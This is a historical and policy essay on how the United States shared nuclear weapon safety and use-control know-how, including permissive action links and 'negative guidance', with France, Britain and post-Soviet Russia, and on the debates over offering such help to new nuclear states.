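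President Ford expanded the missile program in June 1975. The French could now get help in protecting missiles against nuclear effects, and some basic information about how materials used in weapons behave, but still no Restricted Data. They kept asking about the trigger, and President Giscard d'Estaing told Ford and Kissinger that it would help if the Americans could tell his people more "negatively". That autumn Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's aide, told the French that the White House had not approved negative guidance because it might violate the Atomic Energy Act. American officials had discussed such guidance two years earlier as a way around the law.

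The cooperation probably did go ahead, though the documents released so far don't establish when. The evidence comes from Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton who interviewed more than 100 former officials in the 1980s. Ullman thought the cooperation was probably most intense under President Carter. Some of those interviewed admitted that nobody knew what American scientists had told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk. A White House has much less control over the hints scientists give in person than over the documents it sends abroad.

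The declassified documents do not support two claims that later accounts of PALs often make: that American scientists used negative guidance to help France with locks, and that the purpose was to get round the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Galley's request concerned the warhead's trigger. Locks were part of the safety talks, where the Americans could explain the principles openly and did not need negative guidance. Scientists may also have passed on some informal advice about locks through negative guidance, but that is a guess.

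The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not forbid the United States to help France with weapon design, because France was a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency still worried about how such help would affect the treaty's credibility and Germany. In 1975 Sonnenfeldt told the French that the treaty complicated their separate wish to test weapons underground in Nevada, but he named the Atomic Energy Act as the barrier to negative guidance. American scientists reportedly used negative guidance again with Russian colleagues in the 1990s. Russia was also a nuclear-weapon state, and the legal difficulty was again secrecy.

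### The disclosure of 1989

In 1985 the United States and France amended their 1961 agreement to allow the exchange of certain secret information on the "safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities and installations". The original agreement had not covered safety, so when Nixon approved safety talks in 1971, the instructions excluded secret material. The amendment gave France a formal basis for receiving some of that material.

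The public learned about the wider program in 1989, when Ullman published "The Covert French Connection" in *Foreign Policy*. The article described years of American help to the French nuclear force and concluded that this help "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". Ullman argued that the 1958 amendment had implicitly limited cooperation on weapons to Britain, then the only ally with nuclear weapons. Ullman did not consider the help a mistake, believing that it had strengthened NATO and repaired some of the damage from de Gaulle's withdrawal from the alliance's military command.

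President George H. W. Bush's administration confirmed the cooperation the same day and denied that it was illegal. The White House and the State Department said in a joint statement that the cooperation had been "entirely consistent" with the Atomic Energy Act, and cited the 1961 agreement and its amendment. They also objected to the word "covert", saying that both governments had known all about the cooperation and that it involved no intelligence work. A Pentagon spokesman added that technicians from the two countries had met several times a year since 1972, and that the United States had helped to make French missiles and their command systems more effective and harder to destroy.

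Both sides can be largely right if they are talking about different kinds of help. The safety talks look lawful. Officials consulted the responsible committee of Congress, told the delegation to withhold secrets, and later obtained an amendment that explicitly covered the subject. Much of the missile work also seems to have been within the rules, and Ullman conceded that much of the technology was unclassified and that the exchanges had mostly avoided warhead design. The charge of illegality has more force against negative guidance on the trigger, because the 1961 agreement did not cover it and the White House itself had doubted in 1975 that it was legal. Ullman's broader argument about the 1958 amendment does not quite work, because the amendment never mentions Britain and sets a test that any sufficiently advanced ally could in principle pass.

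Help with safety and control was thus the easiest part of the French program to defend at every stage. It divided the government least, Congress heard about it before the other parts, and it ended up in a written agreement. An official who wanted to share locks with another country could fairly cite it as a precedent, as long as nobody confused it with the warhead help given alongside it.

### Britain, which had the most access

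None of these restrictions had much effect on Britain. British and American scientists have routinely exchanged weapon designs under an agreement signed in July 1958, which the new paragraph (c) made possible. If access to American technology were enough to produce locks, Britain should have been the first foreign country to have them on its weapons.

In 1966 the British government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, recommended fitting permissive action links (PALs) to British weapons. The Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders in difficult circumstances. The BBC reported in 2007 that the WE.177, the bomb that British aircraft carried from 1966 until 1998, had no coded lock. To arm it, someone opened a panel and turned a cylindrical key like those used for bicycle locks. Britain's missile submarines have no PALs either,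 and rely on procedures that require several crew members to act together.

Britain's lack of PALs on its submarines matched American practice. The US Navy also went without PALs at sea for decades, reasoning that a submarine was unlikely to be captured, no foreigners had custody of the weapons, and a submerged boat might not receive a code in time. Those reasons do not apply to a bomb at an air base. The United States put locks on its bombs in Europe, but Britain preferred to trust its officers, even though it had fuller access to the technology than any other ally.

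## The argument over helping new nuclear states, 1981–1996

American officials had discussed locks for nuclear weapons with Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear forces. In the early 1980s, American analysts began to ask whether to make a similar offer to countries that were only just acquiring the bomb. They disagreed about how much danger those countries posed. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. He expected new owners to guard their weapons carefully, because a mistake could lead to their own destruction. If he was right, outsiders had little reason to help them secure those weapons.

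Lewis Dunn, who had studied proliferation at the Hudson Institute think tank, was less confident. In *Controlling the Bomb* (1982), Dunn still put prevention first but wanted the United States to plan for the countries that got the bomb anyway. The measures he discussed included technical help to prevent accidents and unauthorized use.

In 1987 the political scientist Dan Caldwell proposed in the journal *Survival* that the United States share PALs with other nuclear powers. Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996) quote his article at length in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*. Caldwell's examples, more political than technical, suggested that the French or Chinese government might one day need to keep its weapons from its own officers. France had lived through a generals' revolt, and in 1971 China's defense minister, Lin Biao, died on a plane heading for the Soviet Union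 after a reported attempt to overthrow Mao.

Caldwell also found signs that Washington had considered wider sharing before. In 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, concluded that the United States should consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices and with something else that is blanked out in the released text. A committee member remembered discussing PALs, so Caldwell thought the missing words might well refer to them.

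Caldwell's article also provides some of the better evidence on whether the Americans approached Moscow about PALs in 1971, which is uncertain. He cites Sidney Graybeal, who helped negotiate that year's agreement on nuclear accidents. According to Graybeal, the Americans were prepared to give the Soviets information about PALs, but the Soviets showed no interest and received none. This is one man's recollection, but it makes it more likely that the Americans did raise PALs in 1971, as they had before.

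The same year, Peter Stein and Peter Feaver published *Assuring control of nuclear weapons* (1987), a short history of the locks on American nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union broke up, the discussion moved to countries outside the five recognized nuclear states. Giles's *Safeguarding the Undeclared Nuclear Arsenals* (1993) discussed India, Israel and Pakistan. None of the three then admitted to having an arsenal, which made it hard for them to accept locks for their weapons.

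Seven officers at the Air Command and Staff College in Alabama made the bluntest call for a new policy, after Congress had told the military's colleges to study proliferation. They wrote in *Safety, Security, and Stability* (Collins, Durham-Ruiz and colleagues, 1995) that the United States had refused to help proliferating countries make their arsenals safer, and that "we believe this policy should change." Frketic and colleagues, four officers on a fellowship at Harvard, more cautiously presented help as an option that might become the best one in the distant future, and did not insist that it suited the new nuclear states of 1996.

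### The case for helping

Both groups of officers assumed that some countries would get nuclear weapons whatever Washington did. Frketic and colleagues warned that an accidental explosion in one of those countries could kill millions of people, and that a nuclear-armed neighbor might mistake it for an attack. They thought the usual responses could make an accident more likely, because sanctions would leave the new nuclear state with less money for guarding its weapons and a military strike might itself set one off.

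Collins and colleagues added that India and Pakistan had an even more direct interest in each other's safety than the superpowers had, because fallout from an accident in Pakistan could kill people in India, while an accident in Arkansas would not have harmed anybody in the Soviet Union. They were referring to a 1980 accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in which a maintenance worker dropped a wrench socket into a missile silo and punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded and threw its warhead out of the silo. The warhead's safety features worked, but a poorer country's warhead might not have had them.

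The Damascus accident is a good argument for sharing safety technology, but it has little bearing on locks, since no coded switch would have stopped the fuel from burning. The officers often wrote as though the same help would address both accidents and unauthorized use, and much of their most vivid evidence concerns accidents.

Their evidence from past transfers is weaker still. Frketic and colleagues counted American help to Britain, France and the Soviet Union as a success because nobody had ever detonated a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority. China, India, Israel and Pakistan had the same record without American locks, and Britain had seen the locks and decided not to use them. The record is reassuring about nuclear weapons in general, but it can't show that American help made the difference.

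### What Feaver expected of new nuclear states

Feaver returned to the subject with *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992). Reliable data on how such countries controlled their weapons were scarce, so he reasoned from the pressures any new nuclear government would face. He started from the always/never problem. Measures that stop officers from firing without an order also tend to make it harder for them to fire when the government would want them to, especially if an enemy has just killed the people who could give the order.

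Feaver distinguished two ways of handling this. Under assertive control, political leaders keep a tight hold on the weapons and accept some risk that the weapons will not be usable in time. Under delegative control, field commanders can use the weapons themselves, which makes retaliation more certain but unauthorized use easier. A government that distrusts its army will lean toward assertive control, while one that expects a surprise attack and has only a few weapons to lose will lean toward delegation. A new nuclear state with a hostile neighbor and a history of coups has strong reasons to do both.

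A lock might therefore be more useful to such a state than to a secure one, because a president who distrusts the generals can give them the weapon but keep the code that unlocks it.

Feaver's framework has lasted partly because few people have tried to replace it. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, judged that the work of Feaver and the political scientist Scott Sagan, from the years just after the Cold War, was still the most direct attempt to explain how new nuclear states control their weapons. Narang (2020), who had relied on the assertive/delegative distinction in an earlier book, admitted to a "long-standing uneasiness" with it. Neither label alone fits well if a government holds its weapons tightly in peacetime but plans to release them to commanders in a crisis. The crisis arrangements probably matter more for the risk of unauthorized use.

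An American official also cannot use a deductive framework to determine how good a particular country's controls are. The official could infer from it that an army with a record of coups is a reason for concern, but would still need to know where the warheads are and who has the keys.

### Rewarding countries that build the bomb

Governments that have given up nuclear weapons expect those that build them to be penalized. If the United States condemns a weapons program for years and then sends engineers to make the weapons more secure, the next government considering building nuclear weapons may take the condemnation less seriously.

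Frketic and colleagues replied that a country spends enormous sums on a bomb because it thinks it needs one for its security, and that it makes this decision long before anyone in Washington considers helping it with use controls. Collins and colleagues added that the United States could choose forms of help that did not make the weapons more capable.

This is a good reply about the lock itself, since no country would build a bomb to get one, but it is less convincing about status. Frketic and colleagues accepted that countries seek nuclear weapons partly for prestige, and wrote that help should not raise a new nuclear state's standing. But a visit by American weapons engineers would be hard to present as a sign of disapproval. The United States could keep the visit secret, as it did with much of its help to France, but would risk a worse scandal if the secret came out later.

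The United States would like aspiring nuclear states to believe that it will never help them, but once one of them has built a weapon, helping may be the safest thing to do. An aspiring state that foresees this will discount the threat. A government that has vowed never to pay ransom has a similar problem, because it wants everyone to believe the vow before a kidnapping and wants the hostage back afterward. The officers compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who can't coordinate both end up worse off, but the ransom case is a closer match.

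The effect of refusing to share use-control locks depends on how much it adds to the other penalties a country faces. In 1990, American law forced President George H. W. Bush to cut off military and economic aid to Pakistan over its nuclear program. Withholding locks was a small punishment by comparison, and a country willing to lose that aid was unlikely to change course over locks.

Steven Miller, who directed Harvard's international security program, made the objection in legal terms in a 1993 book chapter. He argued that giving any post-1967 nuclear state information or technology concerning nuclear weapons would violate the US obligation under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to assist non-nuclear-weapon states, even if the only motive was safety. Frketic and colleagues replied that the treaty forbids help with control that makes weapons easier to use, while they were proposing control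 that prevents use. But a lock can do both. It stops a colonel from firing a weapon, but it may also make a president willing to send the colonel a weapon that would otherwise have stayed in a depot.

### Locks and the readiness of weapons

The worry that better locks would make the Soviet Union readier to go on alert dated from 1969. It is more serious for a new nuclear state, which may keep its weapons in parts because it has no other way to control them. Frketic and colleagues called the conflict between safety and readiness the most widely recognized drawback of helping. They observed that past administrations had chosen to help anyway, but that precedent doesn't answer the objection.

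If Caldwell's account is right, the Kennedy administration's reasoning was odd. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union had held back from a full missile alert during the Cuban crisis partly because its leaders lacked confidence in their own controls. The administration then set out to improve Soviet controls, which on that view would remove something that had just restrained Soviet leaders.

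A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that the yearly risk of unauthorized use is 1 when a country keeps its weapons in parts and 10 when it keeps them assembled. The units don't matter. Suppose also that a lock removes 80% of the risk from assembled weapons, which brings it down to 2, and does nothing for weapons in parts. The average risk then depends on how much of the time the weapons are assembled:

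| Share of the time weapons are assembled | Average risk without locks | Average risk with locks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A tenth | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Half | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Always | 10.0 | 2.0 |

In every row, locks either reduce the risk or make no difference. The objection is that having locks may move a country to a different row. A country that keeps its weapons assembled a tenth of the time has a risk of 1.9 without locks and 1.1 with them. But if the locks make its leaders confident enough to keep the weapons assembled all the time, the risk rises to 2.0, slightly higher than before it had locks.

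With these numbers, a country that kept its weapons assembled a tenth of the time before it had locks is better off with them as long as it keeps the weapons assembled less than 90% of the time afterward. With a slightly better lock, one that cut the risk by more than 81%, even permanent assembly would be safer than the original arrangement. For a country that never assembled its weapons, locks can only leave the risk unchanged or raise it.

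A country that assembles its weapons a tenth of the time probably does so in crises, when officers are frightened and communications are poor. The risk during those weeks may therefore be well above 10, in which case the calculation understates the value of a lock. But it also overstates the case for locks by leaving out other dangers of permanent assembly, such as a hasty launch on a false warning, since a lock does not stop a president who gives a valid order by mistake.

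The officers' proposals fit this pattern only partly. Collins and colleagues thought that India and Pakistan already kept warheads apart from delivery systems, and rated this separation adequate in both countries. They recommended coded locks as well. For Israel they recommended locks but not separation, because Israel is small, its enemies could strike deep into it within hours, and a depot of unassembled weapons would invite an attack. If they were right that Israel had to keep its weapons nearly ready, it was near the bottom of the table, where locks help most and can do little to change how ready the weapons are. India and Pakistan were near the top, where the benefit was smallest and the possible harm greatest.

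Collins and colleagues had a partial answer, because they wanted India and Pakistan to accept locks as part of a package that included continued separation and low alert. But they deliberately did not address which measures mattered most or how to negotiate them. A government that found the restrictions inconvenient could drop them and keep the locks, which the United States could hardly recover.

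### Secrets on both sides

American officials also had to consider whether explaining a lock to another country would reveal how to open an American one. Frketic and colleagues thought the United States could share its safety and security measures, "especially the early versions," without giving away sensitive information. This is surely right for the simple locks of the early 1960s.

The reply doesn't cover two American safety technologies that Collins and colleagues proposed giving Israel: a less sensitive type of high explosive, and the system of stronglinks and weaklinks. Both are deep inside a weapon, so sharing them raises the same problems of secrecy and treaty law as sharing a modern PAL.

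The recipient has secrets to protect too. Frketic and colleagues expected a hostile state to suspect that Washington wanted information about its arsenal, or enough control over it to stop the weapons from working. To reassure such a state, they stressed that their proposal involved no "overt attempt" to gain access to its nuclear program. That wording would not have reassured a careful reader, because it did not rule out a covert attempt.

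Collins and colleagues had been franker the year before, listing intelligence among the reasons to help, since American advisers might learn how many weapons a country had, how powerful they were and how far its missiles could reach. A Pakistani general who read this would have concluded that his suspicions were correct. The intelligence would benefit Washington, but advertising that benefit makes countries less likely to accept help, especially those with the most to hide.

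### Votes at home and trouble with neighbors

Frketic and colleagues thought any proposal would first need domestic support. They had watched Congress cut the budget for securing and dismantling former Soviet weapons, even though supporters could tell voters that the money was destroying an old enemy's arsenal. Locks for a new nuclear state would be harder to justify, because the weapons would remain in service.

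They replied that the help would cost little compared with an arms race or a war, and that Congress had paid for the Soviet program only because it feared loose weapons. But politics was always likely to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of the equipment. A member of Congress who votes for locks has to explain why American taxpayers are paying to improve a foreign nuclear arsenal, and if the locks work, the member has no visible result to point to. Fear of an accident might change this, though probably only after an accident or a near miss.

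Other countries would also react. Frketic and colleagues noted that helping Pakistan would affect American relations with India, and that Japan and South Korea might see help for North Korea as a hostile act. Giving Pakistan locks without telling India would cause a scandal if the secret leaked, but announcing it in advance might look to India like support for Pakistan's bomb. Collins and colleagues proposed a bilateral arrangement in which both countries would accept the same measures. This would reduce the problem if both could be persuaded to join at about the same time.

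### Countries that may not need the help

Waltz's optimism leads to a more awkward objection to helping. A country with ten warheads in two guarded depots may already control them tightly, and it can watch them much more closely than the United States could watch the thousands it had spread across Europe. If so, outside help would reduce a small risk slightly while still weakening the non-proliferation rules.

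Collins and colleagues had trouble showing otherwise. They listed many measures that India, Pakistan and Israel needed and marked which ones each country had, relying on unclassified sources and a comparison with the early American program. The United States, for instance, had taken fifteen years to start checking the reliability of people who handled nuclear weapons. That is a fair reason to suspect that a younger program lacks such checks, but a country whose leaders fear their own army might start them sooner.

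Supporters of help could answer that tight peacetime control may depend on keeping the weapons in parts, and may loosen quickly in a crisis. A lock would then be worth having even in a well-run arsenal. Small arsenals also tend to grow. But this answer assumes that the country would assemble its weapons in a crisis, which is the danger raised in the readiness objection, so supporters have to believe that it would do so with or without locks.

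Another difficulty is that an orderly government with a disciplined army, which can install locks, distribute the codes sensibly and keep them secret, is also the least likely to suffer an unauthorized launch. A government that fears a coup needs locks more, but it has to decide whom to trust with the codes. Collins and colleagues suggested that in Israel the prime minister alone should hold them. This would settle any doubt about civilian control, but if the prime minister died, Israel's weapons of last resort could be left locked.

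### Condemn, strike or assist

*Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996), which Feaver later wrote with Emerson Niou, a specialist in mathematical models of politics, examines how the United States should choose between helping new nuclear states and the alternatives. It begins with a problem in American policy, which is that the international rules that deny nuclear supplies to a defiant country also make that country more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal.

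Their models have two players, the United States and a country that is acquiring the bomb. The United States can go on condemning the program in the hope that the country gives it up. It can attack and try to destroy the program. Or it can accept that prevention has failed and help make the weapons safer. Three things drive the result:

- **American preferences.** Feaver and Niou distinguish a "purist" government from a "pragmatist" one. Broadly, a purist puts stopping the spread of weapons above everything else, and a pragmatist will trade some of that goal for safety.
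- **The kind of country.** It may be large or small, friendly or hostile, and more or less willing to take risks.
- **The phase it has reached.** It may not yet have a usable weapon, may have built weapons without deploying them, may be deploying them, or may have finished doing so.

A simpler comparison than theirs shows how these fit together. Let *S* be the safety gained by helping, *r* the chance that continued pressure makes the country disarm, *V* the value of that outcome, and *C* the damage that helping does to non-proliferation elsewhere. If helping means giving up on disarmament, it beats condemnation when *S* > *rV* + *C*. A purist sets *V* and *C* so high that this almost never happens. A pragmatist's answer changes over time. At first, *S* is small because there is little to make safe, and *r* is larger because the country might still be persuaded to disarm. By the time the weapons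 are deployed, *S* has grown and *r* has shrunk.

An attack also becomes less attractive as the program advances, because the target may be able to retaliate with any weapons that survive. Washington is unlikely to attack a friendly country at any stage, and attacking a large one may be too dangerous. The case for help is therefore strongest when a pragmatist government faces a country that has already deployed its weapons and is either friendly or too strong to attack. The Soviet Union in 1962 and France in the 1970s fit that description.

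Both groups of officers expected help to give Washington influence that it could later use to reverse the recipient's nuclear program, so they would have objected to the assumption that help ends the hope of disarmament. Help could also make disarmament less likely, because a government has less reason to give up weapons that have become safer to keep.

Feaver and Niou gave special attention to small enemies, using North Korea as their example. They treated this case as a signaling game, in which each side knows things about itself that the other has to infer from its behavior. For instance, the United States may or may not be willing to attack, and North Korea may be more or less afraid of an attack. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. North Korea prefers an equilibrium in which the United States never attacks, even if it is willing to, while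 the United States prefers one in which North Korea never deploys its weapons, however little it fears an attack.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that North Korea would gain 1 from deploying its weapons in peace and lose 4 if the United States attacked in response. It should deploy if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 20%, because at 20% the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). The United States wants North Korea to believe the chance is higher, while North Korea wants the United States to believe it is reckless enough to deploy anyway.

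An early offer of locks would weaken the American position in this contest, because North Korea would think the United States less likely to bomb weapons that it was offering to help secure. Help is therefore hardest to justify for a small, hostile country that has not yet deployed weapons, although that is also when its engineers could most easily build a lock into a warhead. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and went on to build an arsenal without an American attack, which is close to the outcome that Feaver and Niou thought it preferred.

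## Help to Russia after the Soviet collapse, 1988 to today

While American analysts were arguing over help for new nuclear states, the United States was already helping a much larger nuclear power. From late 1991 it offered the Soviet Union, and then Russia, equipment to protect nuclear warheads. Engineers from the two countries' weapons laboratories later developed some protective systems together. Several of them had first met in 1988, before the Soviet Union collapsed.

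### Two explosions in 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1987 they still could not agree on how to check the size of an explosion, so they sent senior weapons scientists to Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the solution was for each country to set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while the other measured it there. The teams did this in Nevada in August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The treaty took effect in 1990.

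The experiment taught the scientists how to work together without giving away secrets. In one method of measurement, engineers lower a cable near the explosive and time how fast the shock wave crushes it. The Soviet side feared that the cable would also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed something about the weapon. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of the weapons laboratory in the closed city of Snezhinsk, recalled in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) that at first the Soviet scientists could hardly explain this worry without disclosing something sensitive. The two sides then agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not require.

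Avrorin considered trust the most important result. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, also valued the personal contact above the monitoring procedures. Mikhailov later became Russia's minister of atomic energy and signed the 1994 agreement on warhead safety. Avrorin led the Russian scientists who met an American team in Ekaterinburg in July 1993 to plan joint work.

The participants recalled the experiment after years of working on the cooperation that followed, so they had reason to think well of it. Rodion Voznyuk, also from Snezhinsk, admitted that he and his colleagues had expected it to be a one-off whose importance would fade. It might well have been a one-off if the Soviet collapse had not left the Russian institutes short of money and American officials worried about loose warheads. Yuri Barmakov, who directed a Moscow weapons institute, said that curiosity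 and money first drew his staff into the cooperation. Jeffrey Ding later made trust between scientists central to his explanation of such transfers, but in this case the need and opportunity to cooperate arose at about the same time as the trust.

### Blankets, railcars and containers

Congress passed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act in November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow. The program, known as Nunn–Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, began with $400 million from the Pentagon's budget. Mikhailov, who was in Washington as the bill went through Congress, was most interested in emergency equipment for nuclear accidents and containers for storing plutonium.

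In May 1992 Sandia's staff showed Russian visitors an armored Kevlar blanket that had just stopped a bullet. The blankets were meant to protect warheads in transit from small-arms fire. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon delivered them by June 1993 for $3.3 million, under budget. But by then Russia had brought home the warheads for short-range weapons from their scattered sites. The blankets could still protect the long-range warheads that had yet to leave Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The United States did not ship its first kits for making railcars more secure until April 1994.

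The Pentagon also lost $218 million of the first $400 million because it failed to commit the money in time. Annual funding later grew to more than $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. But the equipment delivered was not always installed. Digges (2002), reporting for the environmental group Bellona, found American-supplied security equipment sitting unused in Russia about a decade after the program began.

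Blankets and railcars protect a warhead from the outside, so American engineers needed to know very little about the warhead. The plutonium containers were slightly harder, because their designers had to know roughly how large the plutonium cores were and how much heat they gave off. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the containers at Sandia, described these as delicate subjects. His Russian counterpart, Rady Ilkaev, worked out which questions needed answers and dismissed the rest.

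### The agreement of December 1994

The second kind of help was an exchange of technical information about warheads. In December 1992, Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos told the Americans that they might have problems taking warheads apart and that some cooperation could help. Neither government was ready for a formal agreement, so the laboratories started with subjects not specific to weapons.

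Sandia set aside $1 million for the purpose. By the end of September 1993, the American laboratories had 40 small projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth a total of $500,000. The first joint symposium opened in Snezhinsk at about the same time and drew more than 170 experts, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Symposia*. Three more followed by the end of 1994. The scientists discussed risk analysis, transport, hazardous materials and human reliability, but avoided sensitive subjects.

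In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, usually called WSSX, which took effect in June 1995. The US and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) allowed exchanges on three subjects:

- safety and security while warheads were being taken apart;
- the protection of warheads and their components "through external means";
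- how to judge what published material revealed about warhead design, and what it was safe to publish.

The work on external protection included controlling access to stored warheads, detecting tampering and monitoring containers. Olga Vorontsova, of the weapons laboratory in Sarov, said one reason for the work was the threat of a terrorist on the inside, which had been unthinkable in Soviet times. That threat was similar to the problem of unauthorized use that had led Americans to build locks.

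The agreement covered only unclassified information, although the 1994 change to the Atomic Energy Act could have allowed more. Either side could still mark information as sensitive, which required the other to limit access to it and get permission before passing it to a third party. The two countries' laboratories could therefore discuss, for example, a weakness in a storage procedure without revealing it to potential thieves, which American officials could not have done in the 1960s.

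The exchange helped the Russians in ways unrelated to locks. At a workshop on dismantlement in Sarov in June 2000, Livermore scientists explained how they used a solvent to remove high explosive stuck to other warhead parts, and their hosts called the explanation a gift. After the September 2001 attacks, the two countries added more than 36 counterterrorism projects.

### TOBOS, a monitor for warhead containers

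The work that came closest to use control was AMIS, a system for monitoring stored warheads, and TOBOS, the larger project that grew out of it. TOBOS is the Russian acronym for "technologies for securing the safety of dangerous systems." The main Russian partner was VNIIA, the Moscow institute that Barmakov directed, which is roughly the counterpart of Sandia.

Engineers from the two institutes describe the early tests in Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, in *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*. With Sandia's support, VNIIA refurbished a building in southern Moscow to imitate the work of a Defense Ministry warhead depot, and opened it in December 1999. A test ran as follows:

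1. A truck brought in a container, and a crane unloaded it.
2. Staff inspected the container, checked its contents, attached a monitoring device and entered it in the inventory.
3. They opened the vault under strict procedures and placed the container at its assigned station.
4. Once they had secured the room, the device on each container regularly reported its security and inventory status to an alarm station in the building and to VNIIA's main laboratory, about 15 kilometers away.

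The system alerted guards when someone opened a room or interfered with a container, and somebody then had to respond. Unlike a PAL, it did not block a warhead from arming. The second reporting site mattered because a local commander who wanted to take a warhead might be able to silence his own depot's alarm station but not the one at headquarters. The monitoring device stayed outside the container, so its designers needed to know little about the warhead's arming circuits.

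TOBOS moved the system from the laboratory to the military. The Defense Ministry directorate in charge of Russia's warheads offered a research center in northern Saint Petersburg, where engineers tested versions for storage buildings, trucks and trains. Specialists from the Russian military and the Pentagon took part along with the laboratories, which seems to have been rare under WSSX. Greg Mann of Sandia dated the project to the agreement's last five years, 2000 to 2005.

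Russia would not accept American equipment for this job, probably because a device that sits beside a warhead, records what happens to it and sends out reports is very much what a foreign spy would want to plant. A Russian security officer might never be sure that an American circuit board was safe, even though he could check an armored blanket in a few minutes. Russian institutes and companies therefore built AMIS themselves.

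Sandia contributed money, experience and its own comparable system, T-1. VNIIA tested a T-1 in Moscow, and Sandia tested an AMIS. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA said the exchange showed that both systems worked and did much the same things. It let Russian engineers see how the Americans had solved the problem, and no American electronics had to be installed in a Russian depot. American scientists reportedly also gave Russian colleagues negative guidance, as they had the French.

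The Russian military seems to have used some of the results. Sviridov says that after TOBOS ended, work continued on introducing some of its technologies at Defense Ministry facilities. But he helped build the system, and nobody has published how many depots received it or whether it ever detected an intruder.

### Whether either side shared a lock

No public evidence shows that either the United States or Russia gave the other the design of a lock. WSSX excluded secret information, such as the inner workings of a PAL, and limited protection work to external means, which ruled out locks built into warheads. A related June 1996 protocol on keeping the two stockpiles safe without nuclear tests directed scientists to avoid any direct application to warheads.

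They may still have discussed general principles. Ilkaev said that the Americans were ahead in technical safety measures and that his colleagues wanted to learn about those measures. A Russian delegation visited Sandia to see equipment for preventing nuclear accidents, and he called the meeting completely unclassified. The stronglink principle would have suited such a meeting, although no published account records anyone explaining it.

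Russia probably had little need for American use-control technology, since it seems to have inherited Soviet locks. Its urgent problems in the 1990s were moving, guarding and dismantling thousands of warheads with very little money.

### Did the aid pay for new Russian weapons?

Critics in Washington argued that American aid freed Russian money for modernizing the nuclear force. If the United States supplied railcar equipment that Russia would otherwise have bought, Russia could spend the savings on missiles, even though it had received goods rather than cash.

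The better reply is that Russia would not have bought most of the equipment itself. If Russia would have paid for a fifth of a $100 million program, the aid frees $20 million and adds $80 million worth of security. A critic who thinks that the aid freed nearly all of the money must therefore also think that Russia was about to secure its own warheads. Evidence from the 1990s suggests otherwise. Vorontsova said that Russia was supposed to share the cost of WSSX projects but could not afford to, although her laboratory paid for some of them. The objection is stronger for work that Russia had to do anyway, such as destroying missiles under a treaty, and it became stronger in the 2000s as the Russian budget recovered.

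The critics had a better argument when they said that American help preserved Russian weapons expertise. Russia's weapons institutes received contracts when they badly needed them, and Lev Ryabev, a deputy minister of atomic energy, said that joint scientific work had helped the scientists who maintained Russian warheads. American policy openly accepted this. The aims of a directive that President Clinton signed in March 1996 included sustaining the competence of the people responsible for both countries' stockpiles. American officials judged that an experienced Russian scientist was safer than an unemployed one, or than a beginner looking after an aging warhead. That was reasonable in 1996, but the policy helped preserve skills that Russia later used for new weapons.

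In return for the aid, Congress set conditions on human rights, chemical and biological weapons, and Russian military cooperation with Iran. Finlay and Rojansky, who argued for similar aid to Pakistan, found little evidence that the conditions had worked and thought they had hampered the program.

### How the cooperation ended

WSSX's problems began while it was doing well. When the two governments renewed it in 2000, they added cooperation on dismantlement, in wording that Paul White of Los Alamos called deliberately ambiguous. The program gained more money and more institutes, and its scientists began to study how one country could confirm that the other had dismantled a warhead. An inspector has to learn something about a warhead to confirm this, so the work moved closer to the secrets that everyone had avoided until then. Russian authorities rejected some of the work, and Voznyuk said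 that politicians told his institute in 2003 not to sign new contracts.

The agreement expired in 2005. Many Americans blamed tighter Russian security, while others, including some Russians, blamed American demands over legal liability. Several Sandia engineers also blamed their own side for adding unrelated projects to an agreement about safety. These explanations are compatible, but the roundtable's participants came mostly from the laboratories and may have been inclined to blame governments. Sandia had no new projects by 2006 and finished the old ones by 2009.

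Nunn–Lugar lasted a little longer. In October 2012 Russia refused to renew the umbrella agreement, the program's legal basis since 1992, saying it no longer matched Russian ideas of how to cooperate. A narrower agreement followed in June 2013. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist who had not seen the text, told The Moscow Times that it mostly concerned sharing expertise with third countries (*US and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal*, 2013). According to Russia Matters, Moscow told Washington in November 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea, that it would cut back what was left.

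Vorontsova said WSSX had shown that two countries could cooperate on sensitive subjects without political friendship. The record only partly supports her. The scientists kept cooperating through several disputes, but they started in the friendliest years between the two governments since 1945, and the work ended when open hostility returned.

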